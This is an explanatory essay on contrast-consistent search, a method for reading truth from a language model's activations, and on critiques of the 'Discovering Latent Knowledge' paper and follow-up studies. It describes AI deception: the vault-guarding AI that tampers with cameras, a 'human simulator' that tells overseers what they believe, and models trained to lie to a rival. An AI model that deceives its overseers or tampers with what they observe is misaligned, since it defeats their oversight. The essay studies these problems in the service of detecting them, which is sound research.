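# Robert_AIZI's Reservations about "Discovering Latent Knowledge"

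## What is contrast-consistent search, and what were the reservations?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out whether a language model represents a statement as true or false, using the model's internal activations instead of the text it produces. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. CCS trains a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations without labels showing which texts are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and reported that it answered yes-or-no questions a little more accurately than the models did when simply asked. Burns and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. Before that, on 27 December 2022, within weeks of the paper's release,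 Robert_AIZI, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, published six reservations about it.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Developers train a language model first to predict human text and then, usually, to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither objective is the same as telling the truth. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on ratings may output errors the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues point out that a larger model probably won't help, because the fault lies in the objective and not in the model's abilities.

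*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK. Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show under each plan, and it carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce footage as reassuring as a plan that stops the thief. Yet the AI must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the footage. Latent knowledge is this kind of information, which the model represents internally whether or not it appears in the output.

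The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions about the vault in simple cases, where people are sure of the right answer, but this may not keep it honest in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that would pass such training equally well. A "direct translator" converts the AI's own picture of the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers as long as the footage isn't misleading, so training doesn't favour the translator. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator.

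Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later made this worry more exact in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such training may still often work in practice, and the theorem does not cover methods that look at something other than behaviour.

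Contrast-consistent search (CCS) reads a model's activations and needs no feedback on answers. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues demanded a strategy that survives every counterexample they can think of. Burns and colleagues set themselves a more modest task in the CCS paper, treating ELK as an empirical problem on which one can make progress with existing models.

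Some recent evidence suggests that a model's output can differ from its internal representation, as the approach requires. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters such as Aristotle, who would deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompting a model into the role changed its statements but had little effect on what it represented as true, although some kinds of further training shifted the representation as well. Part of this evidence comes from truth probes, which are related to CCS, so it partly assumes that probes can measure what a model represents as true.

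### The method on one question

One example in the CCS paper is the question "Are cats mammals?" The first step is to write the question out twice, once with each answer. The result is a contrast pair, where $x^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is right, and CCS does not require knowing which.

The language model then processes both texts. From each run, the experimenter keeps the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), normally from the model's last layer. This gives two long vectors, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. CCS does not change the model's weights.

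These vectors differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is likely to be conspicuous. So the next step, normalization, computes the average vector $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset and subtracts it from each "Yes" text, and does the same with $\mu^-$ for the "No" texts. Both groups now have an average of zero. What remains of the "Yes" text about cats is the way it departs from a typical "Yes" text. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, a step they consider less essential.)

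The probe turns each normalized vector $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The intended reading of $p(x)$ is the probability that the text is true. At the outset $\theta$ is random and the number means nothing. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the following two quantities small, added together and averaged over all the contrast pairs:

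$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is small when at least one probability is close to zero. A few possible outputs for the cat question show how the two losses work together.

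| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent but useless, and only the confidence loss penalizes it. Both losses heavily penalize a probe that outputs a high probability of truth for both answers (0.9 and 0.9). If it outputs a low probability for both (0.1 and 0.1), the confidence loss is small, so the consistency loss is needed to penalize it.

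Burns and colleagues give this explanation for having two terms, but it seems incomplete. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one term or the other removed, using a slightly modified confidence loss. On a dataset of film reviews, the full method reached 87% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 81%, and the consistency loss alone 60%. When they blocked the 0.5-and-0.5 solution by other means, the consistency loss alone did no better. In their account, the confidence loss also steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in contrast-pair data the difference between true and false is often one of those directions.

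A single pair constrains $\theta$ very little, because many directions will separate two vectors. Using one $\theta$ for hundreds of questions at once is supposed to narrow the choice. Burns and colleagues argue that few other features in a language model are likely to share truth's logical structure, so a direction that is consistent and confident across all the pairs probably has to do with truth. Most of the later argument about CCS is about how many other features share that structure.

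The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. These can differ, so CCS averages them. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the cat question, the two estimates are 0.9 and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and their average is 0.85. Because this is above 0.5, CCS predicts "Yes".

A low loss does not show whether a high $p$ means true or false. The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, although one has cats as mammals and the other does not. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every $p$ into $1 - p$ and leaves the loss of a consistent, confident probe unchanged. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups, and someone has to label the groups afterwards. Burns and colleagues suggest a way to do this without labeled data. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so joining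 them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. In their experiments, they instead chose whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

### The experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six language models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. These models date from 2019 to 2022, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The questions came from ten existing datasets, on subjects including the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news articles, whether one sentence implies another, how a short story ends, and everyday physical knowledge. The team turned every question into a choice between two answers and drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), using 60% for training and the rest for testing. They made each answer correct half the time, so blind guessing would score about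 50%. They also phrased each dataset's questions in about nine ways and averaged the results across phrasings.

CCS had two kinds of competitor. In zero-shot prompting, the experimenter asks the model the question and takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also ran a calibrated version, which shifts the threshold until the two answers come out equally often. (RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer questions in this manner, and for them the team used versions with extra training on judging whether one sentence implies another.) The other competitor was logistic regression, a standard supervised probe, which sees the same activations as CCS but learns from the correct answers. Burns and colleagues treat its score as a ceiling. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

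| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The main result is that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. Both averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, which inflates its zero-shot score. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but including it would shrink the advantage of CCS from 4.0 points to 1.2. CCS also depended less on the wording of the question, with an average standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across phrasings, against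 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

### Robert_AIZI's two posts

Robert_AIZI is Robert Huben, who had then been writing a blog about AI safety, *From AI to ZI*, for a couple of months. He later studied the internals of language models and is the first-listed author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), a paper about breaking activations down into parts that people can understand.

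His first post on CCS, *Article Review* (2022), appeared on 22 December and was friendly. It explained the method and why he cared about it. He thought a solution to ELK would come close to solving AI safety, since one could then ask a system whether it planned to kill everyone and trust the answer. CCS appealed to him because it requires no prior knowledge of what the AI believes, and because it uses the AI's internal state, which people trying to catch human liars can't access. He thought it was the right kind of approach, though its accuracy was too low to count as a solution yet. CCS, he wrote, "is cool because it's different, not because it's accurate", and he would have found it about as interesting if it had only matched the other methods.

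The post also prompted an argument about whether anything like CCS is needed. Robert_AIZI had written in a footnote that one cannot simply train an AI to report its beliefs, because the trainer would have to know those beliefs to reward accurate reports. A commenter strongly disagreed, saying it was quite plausible that occasional rewards for truthful answers would produce a model that reports what it believes. Robert_AIZI replied that if trainers check only what is easy to check, the model may learn to answer simple factual questions correctly and make up the rest. The theorem Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 does not settle the argument, because the commenter claimed only that such training could work, not that it was certain to.

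Robert_AIZI kept his complaints for a second post, *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which followed five days later. He gave it two aims, "proper calibration of hype" and suggestions for where the work could go next. It makes six points:

1. The headline score is too small, because a gain of four percentage points still leaves CCS wrong on 29% of questions, far too many for anyone to stake human survival on its answers.
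2. Plain zero-shot prompting may be the wrong baseline, because an opening instruction such as "you are an advanced AI that gives correct answers" might raise a model's accuracy, and Burns and colleagues should have tried both zero-shot prompting and CCS with one.
3. CCS may find something other than the AI's latent knowledge, because any "truth-like" feature (one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities $p$ and $1-p$) fits the method's requirements, and a model that is good at role-play could contain hundreds of these, one for each point of view it can imitate.
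4. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct answers, which shows how well CCS recovers a model's latent knowledge only if that knowledge coincides with the truth.
5. The test of robustness, in which they put absurd questions and answers in front of the real question to mislead the model, is weak evidence for CCS because zero-shot prompting also held up in every model but UnifiedQA.
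6. Normalization may not remove the trace of the answer word, because a feature that registers "Yes" or "No" with occasional errors would keep its sign after the subtraction and could then satisfy the CCS loss very well without having anything to do with truth.

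## Do the accuracy figures support the paper's claims?

Four of Robert_AIZI's six reservations are about measurement: the size of the gain, the choice of baseline, the test of robustness, and the use of correct answers as the standard.

### The size of the gain

Robert_AIZI pointed out that an error rate of 29% is useless for a question like "will you kill us all", but added that this was a first attempt and deserved time to develop. Burns and colleagues had not claimed that the method was accurate enough for such questions. They wanted to show that one can find correct answers in a model's activations without any labels, and they wrote that beating zero-shot prompting wasn't their main goal. Burns also called the method a prototype that still did no better than chance in some cases.

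Only part of the 29% error rate is due to CCS. The supervised probe, which was trained on the correct answers, was still wrong on 16.3% of the questions, so labels would have removed less than half of the errors. The rest probably occurred because these old models lacked the relevant knowledge or because a simple probe couldn't extract it.

CCS's four-point gain over calibrated zero-shot prompting looks more fragile. It covers about a quarter of the 16.5-point gap between prompting and the supervised probe. Much of the gain comes from one model, T5, on which CCS leads by 12.7 points. Without T5, the average lead falls to 1.9 points, and CCS does worse than prompting on RoBERTa.

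CCS has also done poorly in later comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduced a method that searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. CCS scored 67% on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), against 77% for the new method, 63% against 91% on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 53% against 68% on comparisons of chatbot answers (Alpaca). The CCS figures are generous, because they come from its best layer on each dataset. Unsupervised methods did improve after 2022, as Robert_AIZI hoped, but the best results came from a method other than CCS.

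### Naming the groups on the test set

Burns and colleagues used the test answers to decide which of the two groups was the true one, which Robert_AIZI did not mention. This matters for the 71% figure because a probe that gets 30% of the answers right scores 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. Zero-shot prompting was scored without this adjustment, so it could score below 50%.

This rule makes little difference for many probes. A probe that guesses at random on 400 test questions would score about 52% on average instead of 50%. The rule also matters little for a probe that is right 71% of the time, since 25 labeled questions would be enough to name its groups correctly about 99 times in 100. It matters most for probes whose accuracy is often far from 50% in either direction.

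In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the accuracy of randomly initialized CCS probes without training them. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%.

Suppose the true answers form one cluster in activation space and the false answers another. A random direction will often separate the clusters fairly well, but the true answers are equally likely to be on the high or low side. Half of such probes might get 75% right and the other half 25%, for an average of 50%. If we name the groups after the fact, choosing whichever naming gives the higher accuracy, the probes that got 25% now get 75%, and the average rises to 75%.

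Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, "but not by a huge margin". Burns replied in the comments that the margin looked large to him, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold. He doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, but he agreed that future work should compare against them.

I think the numbers bear both of them out, on different claims. Training on the CCS loss clearly improves the probe, as Burns's arithmetic shows. But Burns had also presented it as surprising that one could beat chance at all without labels, and on easy datasets an untrained probe already does so once somebody has named its groups. (Roger's 75% can't be compared directly with the headline 71%, which is an average that includes much harder datasets.)

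Roger also checked whether the probes were consistent on questions they had not trained on. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a CCS loss of 0.2. Trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on test questions, because they often confidently rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. Accuracy stayed high because the final prediction averages the estimates from the two answers, and the probe was usually more confident in the right direction. Burns answered that he thought of CCS as a way of finding two groups, for which accuracy matters more than loss. He added that, since the method needs no labels, one can always train on the questions of interest. This is a reasonable defence of the accuracy figures, but it means no longer interpreting the probe's output as a probability.

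The naming of the groups came up again in January 2024, in a long review of the paper in a LessWrong comment under Burns's companion post. The reviewer thought it weakened the repeated claim that CCS uses no labels, and wished that Burns and colleagues had given it more than a sentence. Based on Roger's experiment and reports from collaborators rather than a new calculation, the reviewer thought that fairer scoring would lower the headline numbers significantly but that the results would generally hold up. The reviewer credited the paper with showing that a simple technique could make progress, but in hindsight no longer found CCS in its original form particularly promising.

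### Would better prompts have closed the gap?

The comparison Robert_AIZI asked for requires the accuracy of zero-shot prompting and of CCS, each with and without an opening instruction to answer correctly.

The paper's own figures suggest that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of method. Calibration alone raised zero-shot accuracy by 4.4 points, slightly more than the lead CCS had left. The wording of the question also mattered, and more for prompting than for CCS. As a rough calculation, a wording one standard deviation better than average would bring prompting to about 73% and CCS to about 74%. (Someone without labels would not know which wording was the good one, and the same wording might not suit both methods.)

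Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, ran an experiment that covers part of what he asked for. They worked mainly at Google DeepMind and used the company's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. From TruthfulQA they took questions together with a proposed answer, and built contrast pairs by appending "true" or "false". They did this with three prompts:

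- The default prompt contained only the question, the answer, and a request to judge it.
- The "literal" prompt first gave an instruction to interpret each question literally, research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless completely certain.
- The "professor" prompt presented the same instruction as one that a Professor Smith had received.

Unsupervised probes were more accurate with the literal and professor prompts than with the default. The difference was clearest for two simpler methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested alongside CCS: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data points into clusters. The pattern was weaker on two smaller models. T5 mostly stayed at chance with every prompt, and an instruction-trained version of T5 showed less systematic differences.

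Farquhar and colleagues count this against the whole approach, arguing that an instruction to take questions literally shouldn't matter if the probes detected knowledge. I don't find this entirely convincing. Many TruthfulQA questions have one answer if you take them literally and another if you answer in the spirit of folklore, so the instruction can change what counts as true. It may also cause the model to assess the answer where it otherwise wouldn't. Burns and colleagues had listed as a condition for CCS to work that the model can evaluate the truth of the text and actually does so while processing it. Still, someone who doesn't know the right answers has no principled way to choose between the three prompts.

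The experiment shows that an opening instruction can make unsupervised probes more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues also mention that the creators of TruthfulQA found that the professor prompt improves the answers models write. Both halves of Robert_AIZI's guess therefore have some support, but the experiment did not compare primed prompting with primed CCS, so it is still unclear whether the four-point lead would hold in that comparison.

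### The misleading prefix

The prefix that Burns and colleagues used to mislead the models gives life expectancy in the United States as 10 years, the president in 1955 as Abraham Lincoln, and the square root of banana as 42. A model that imitates its context should go on to give wrong answers, even if it internally represents the right ones. Robert_AIZI objected that zero-shot prompting had also withstood the prefix in every model but one. The accuracies, in percent, are in an appendix to the CCS paper:

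| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix | Zero-shot, prefix | Change | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | +1.3 | 62.1 | 62.2 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | −0.8 | 78.5 | 75.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | +3.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 | −0.5 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | −2.8 | 71.5 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | −9.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 | +1.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | −2.3 | 77.6 | 75.0 | −2.6 |

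He was right. In the other five models, zero-shot accuracy changes by about three points or less, and in two of them it rises. On DeBERTa, the prefix hurt CCS more than it hurt prompting. Without UnifiedQA (and T0, which the headline average also excludes), zero-shot prompting gains 0.2 points on average and CCS loses about half a point. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in the main text that most models are robust to the prefix, but in the abstract they mention only that CCS stays accurate when they prompt models to give incorrect answers.

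I also doubt that the prefix did what Burns and colleagues intended. In a footnote, they report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike the text the model was trained on. UnifiedQA would then be confused, rather than answering falsely while representing the truth. They do offer some evidence for imitation. On film reviews, UnifiedQA's most probable next words were normally "positive" and "negative", but after the prefix many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. To me this looks more like imitating the form of the answers than their falsehood.

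The UnifiedQA result does show that information about the right answer survives the prefix in the parts of the network further from the output. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. Burns and colleagues normally applied CCS to the encoder. When they applied it to the decoder, the prefix lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for prompting. Like CCS on the encoder, the supervised probe and a PCA-based method kept most of their accuracy under the prefix, so the finding isn't specific to CCS.

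Roger found something similar when he added text after the answer instead of before the question. The added text made no difference on UnifiedQA's encoder. Adding "That's right!" made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a supervised probe remained as accurate as before. CCS was less affected eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J keeps mainly the information used to predict the next word.

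### Correct answers and what the model knows

Burns and colleagues scored CCS by comparing its predictions with the correct answers. Suppose a model has the right answer to 80% of a set of questions and is mistaken about the rest. A method that recovered the model's beliefs perfectly would score 80%, because its faithful reports of the model's mistakes would count as errors. Another method might score 80% by tracking what most people would say. On easy questions, the truth, the model's beliefs and popular opinion nearly always agree, so accuracy doesn't show which of them a method is tracking.

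Robert_AIZI understood why Burns and colleagues relied on accuracy, since nobody had a direct measure of latent knowledge. He worried that CCS might work on factual questions and fail on the ones that matter for safety. They also noted that they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable setup.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Since the same model answers correctly for Alice, it probably has the knowledge it fails to use for Bob. They trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of 12 datasets and eight base models of up to 12 billion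 parameters.

In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53 on the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. Mallen and colleagues then asked how much of the gap between these two numbers each method recovered:

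| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All, including Bob's | 36% |
| CCS | All, including Bob's | 15% |

This is better evidence for the idea behind CCS than anything in the original paper. A probe can recover a good part of a model's latent knowledge in a context where the model gives wrong answers. CCS and PCA also rarely switched to matching Bob's wrong answers. They usually did badly on Bob's questions because they had also done badly on Alice's.

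It is worse evidence for doing without labels. The supervised probe was clearly better, and CCS did worst when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, which is how one would want to use a method that needs no labels. CCS was also sensitive to wording in this setting. On Mistral 7B its share of the gap fell from 67% to zero when they mixed ten or more phrasings of each task, while the supervised probe on contrast pairs only fell from 87% to 83%. (In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues normalized each phrasing separately, which removes some of this variation.)

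A more recent test shows how badly accuracy can mislead when the truth coincides with something else. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit (0 or 1) and had them play a game in which they should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He used supervised probes rather than CCS. The true bit and the answer the game calls for always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either one.

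Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to answer falsely on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on its ally trials, reading the last layer, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair of bits backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000, so the true bit could still be read. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, so accuracy on ally trials did not predict which probe would keep tracking the truth.

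These results seem to contradict those of Mallen and colleagues, whose probes mostly kept tracking the truth when transferred from Alice to Bob. I suspect the difference is largely due to which layers were probed. Mallen and colleagues deliberately chose early layers that already contained the information, and found that probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. In Jayabahu's game, too, probes trained only on ally trials ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers but went wrong near the last layer. His setup is also limited because the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything that should be called knowledge.

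Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested Robert_AIZI's worry about unusual questions more directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the standard datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are, partly because half of the answers are true and every question has a clear answer. Real safety questions often lack these features. Someone searching for malicious code, for example, will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues therefore trained CCS and other methods on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and on mathematics solutions with varying shares of correct ones. In another experiment, they mixed mathematics with political value judgments to see whether the methods would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics.

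The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. All the existing methods tested did significantly worse on the harder datasets than on ordinary ones, and none was reliably good at any of the challenges. The malicious-code task is closest to the kind of question Robert_AIZI had in mind, though it is still about a piece of text and not the model's own plans.

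## Can the method find something other than truth?

A low CCS loss shows only that a probe's outputs for the two halves of each pair are confident and opposite. Robert_AIZI's sixth reservation was that a probe might achieve this by detecting the answer word, which normalization is supposed to prevent. He gave no numerical example, but one is easy to construct.

### The answer word after normalization

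Suppose some feature of the activations is +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", except that it has the wrong sign 5% of the time, independently for each text. Its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 over the "Yes" texts and −0.9 over the "No" texts. Normalization subtracts these averages. A "Yes" text then has the value 0.1 if the feature had the right sign and −1.9 if it had the wrong one, and a "No" text has −0.1 or 1.9. Most values are now much closer to zero, but none has changed sign, so the sign still matches the answer word 95% of the time.

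A probe with a large weight on this feature turns positive values into probabilities near 1 and negative values into probabilities near 0. Its loss depends on which texts in a pair have the wrong sign:

| Texts with the wrong sign | Share of pairs | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" text only | 4.75% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "No" text only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
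| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This word detector has an average loss of about 0.14, while a probe that ignores its input can do no better than 0.2. Training minimizes the loss, so it would select the word detector over a probe that had learned nothing.

Robert_AIZI added that a probe with several layers could do even better by taking a majority vote among several such features. With three features, the vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the loss falls to about 0.02. The linear probe that Burns and colleagues used can't compute a majority vote because it adds the values, so a single error of 1.9 outweighs two correct values of 0.1.

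The argument depends on the kind of error the feature makes. If the feature never errs, the subtraction leaves exactly zero for every text. If its values scatter symmetrically around +1 and −1, the subtraction gives both groups the same distribution around zero. In both cases, nothing is left that reveals the answer word. The word can still be detected in the example because the errors are rare and large, which pulls the average away from the typical value.

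Such a probe would also be easy to notice. It would answer "Yes" to about 90% of the questions regardless of their content, so its accuracy on the CCS paper's balanced datasets would be close to 50%, even with the better labeling of the two groups. It can't explain an average accuracy of 71%, though it might explain some of the cases in which CCS did no better than chance.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the probe had only learned a quirk of one dataset, such as which label is more often correct. They trained CCS on one dataset and applied it to the others, including some with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews, whose answers were words like "Positive" and "Negative", averaged 71.8% accuracy after transfer, slightly more than CCS scored when trained and tested on the same dataset.

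Robert_AIZI asked Burns about the problem by email, and Burns replied that "it also empirically just seems like the method works" and doesn't find stranger features of this kind. That satisfied Robert_AIZI, who said he had raised the possibility only to make people aware of it. The arithmetic supports Burns's claim as long as the answers are balanced.

### When most of the answers are the same

If "Yes" is the correct answer to 95% of the questions, truth behaves like the feature in Robert_AIZI's example. Nearly all "Yes" texts are true and nearly all "No" texts are false, so when normalization removes the effect of the answer word, it also removes most of the difference between true and false. On a scale where true texts start at +1 and false ones at −1, most pairs end up at 0.1 and −0.1.

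Truth still has one advantage over the noisy word feature. Exactly one text in each pair is true, so the two halves still have opposite signs, and a probe could recover every answer if nothing else affected the activations. But activations vary for many reasons, and that variation can hide a gap of 0.2 much more easily than a gap of 2. If "Yes" is always correct, the gap disappears.

Two newcomers to alignment research noticed this while trying to replicate the CCS paper, and they published a test on LessWrong in August 2023. They used some of the original models and datasets, and unbalanced the datasets by discarding questions with one of the two answers. On film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell as the imbalance grew. The decline was smaller on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, and on some datasets CCS was surprisingly robust.

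They also pointed out that balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so the original experiments had used labels in a way the paper did not count. Their example of a realistic use was asking whether each plan an AI proposes would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should almost always be "No". This problem with normalization seems more serious than the one Robert_AIZI described, because it arises in the situations where people would want a lie detector.

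### Arbitrary features

Robert_AIZI's example was one particular feature. Farquhar and colleagues proved something much more general. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Substituting these into the two losses gives

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = 0$$

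$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is always zero. The averaged prediction is $h(q)$ itself. So for every way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe sorts them that way and has a perfect CCS loss.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe. One can pick any set of questions and replace both probabilities for each of them with one minus their value. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged. (The second theorem requires a corrected confidence loss, which treats probabilities near 1 the same as probabilities near 0.)

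The proof is simple because it lets the probe be any function. It shows that these probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that a linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. A language model is unlikely to have a direction for whether a question has an even or odd number of letters. If a dataset has fewer texts than the activations have dimensions, a linear probe can fit nearly any rule on the training questions, but that fit is no reason to expect it to follow the rule on new ones.

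The theorem therefore doesn't refute the claim by Burns and colleagues that few features *in a language model* share truth's logical structure, but it does show that the loss can't justify that claim. Whether CCS finds truth depends on which features the model represents and which of them training finds first, and only experiments can settle that.

### Bananas and sheds

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the method a meaningless feature to find. They built the usual contrast pairs from film reviews, with the review labelled positive in one text and negative in the other. Then they added the word "Banana" to both texts of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts of the rest. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods recovered the reviews' sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the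 added word instead. The researchers trained CCS from 50 random starting points, and a substantial number of the resulting probes also sorted by the added word, with 100% accuracy.

The effect varied with the data and the model. On a dataset of short texts classified by topic, truth remained the more prominent feature in Chinchilla. PCA and k-means still found it, while CCS sometimes found truth and sometimes the added word. An instruction-trained version of T5 was less affected.

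A commenter on LessWrong was puzzled by the result and did not see why CCS would learn a probe that simply detects "Banana". Such a probe gives the same output for both halves of a pair, since both contain the word, and this makes it as inconsistent as a probe can be. Under the corrected loss that Farquhar and colleagues used, its loss would be 1, five times that of a constant guess.

A member of the team replied that CCS had learned a different probe, one that responds to a combination of the two words:

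| End of the text | Plain "Banana" detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| Negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| Negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combination is an "exclusive or" (XOR), whose output depends on whether two features match. It gives the two texts in every pair opposite values, so its loss can be zero, and the averaged prediction is 1 for banana and 0 for shed. Normalization doesn't remove it, because the combination is 1 for half of the "Positive" texts and half of the "Negative" ones.

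This explanation works only if the model has a separate direction for the combination. The commenter found that hard to believe as a general claim about language models. The team member agreed that this was partly speculation, but argued that such combinations would be useful to a model. For example, whether "Negative" correctly describes a review depends on whether the word matches the review's sentiment. The truth feature that CCS is meant to find is therefore the same kind of combination as the banana feature, and it is hard to design a normalization that removes the banana feature but keeps the truth feature.

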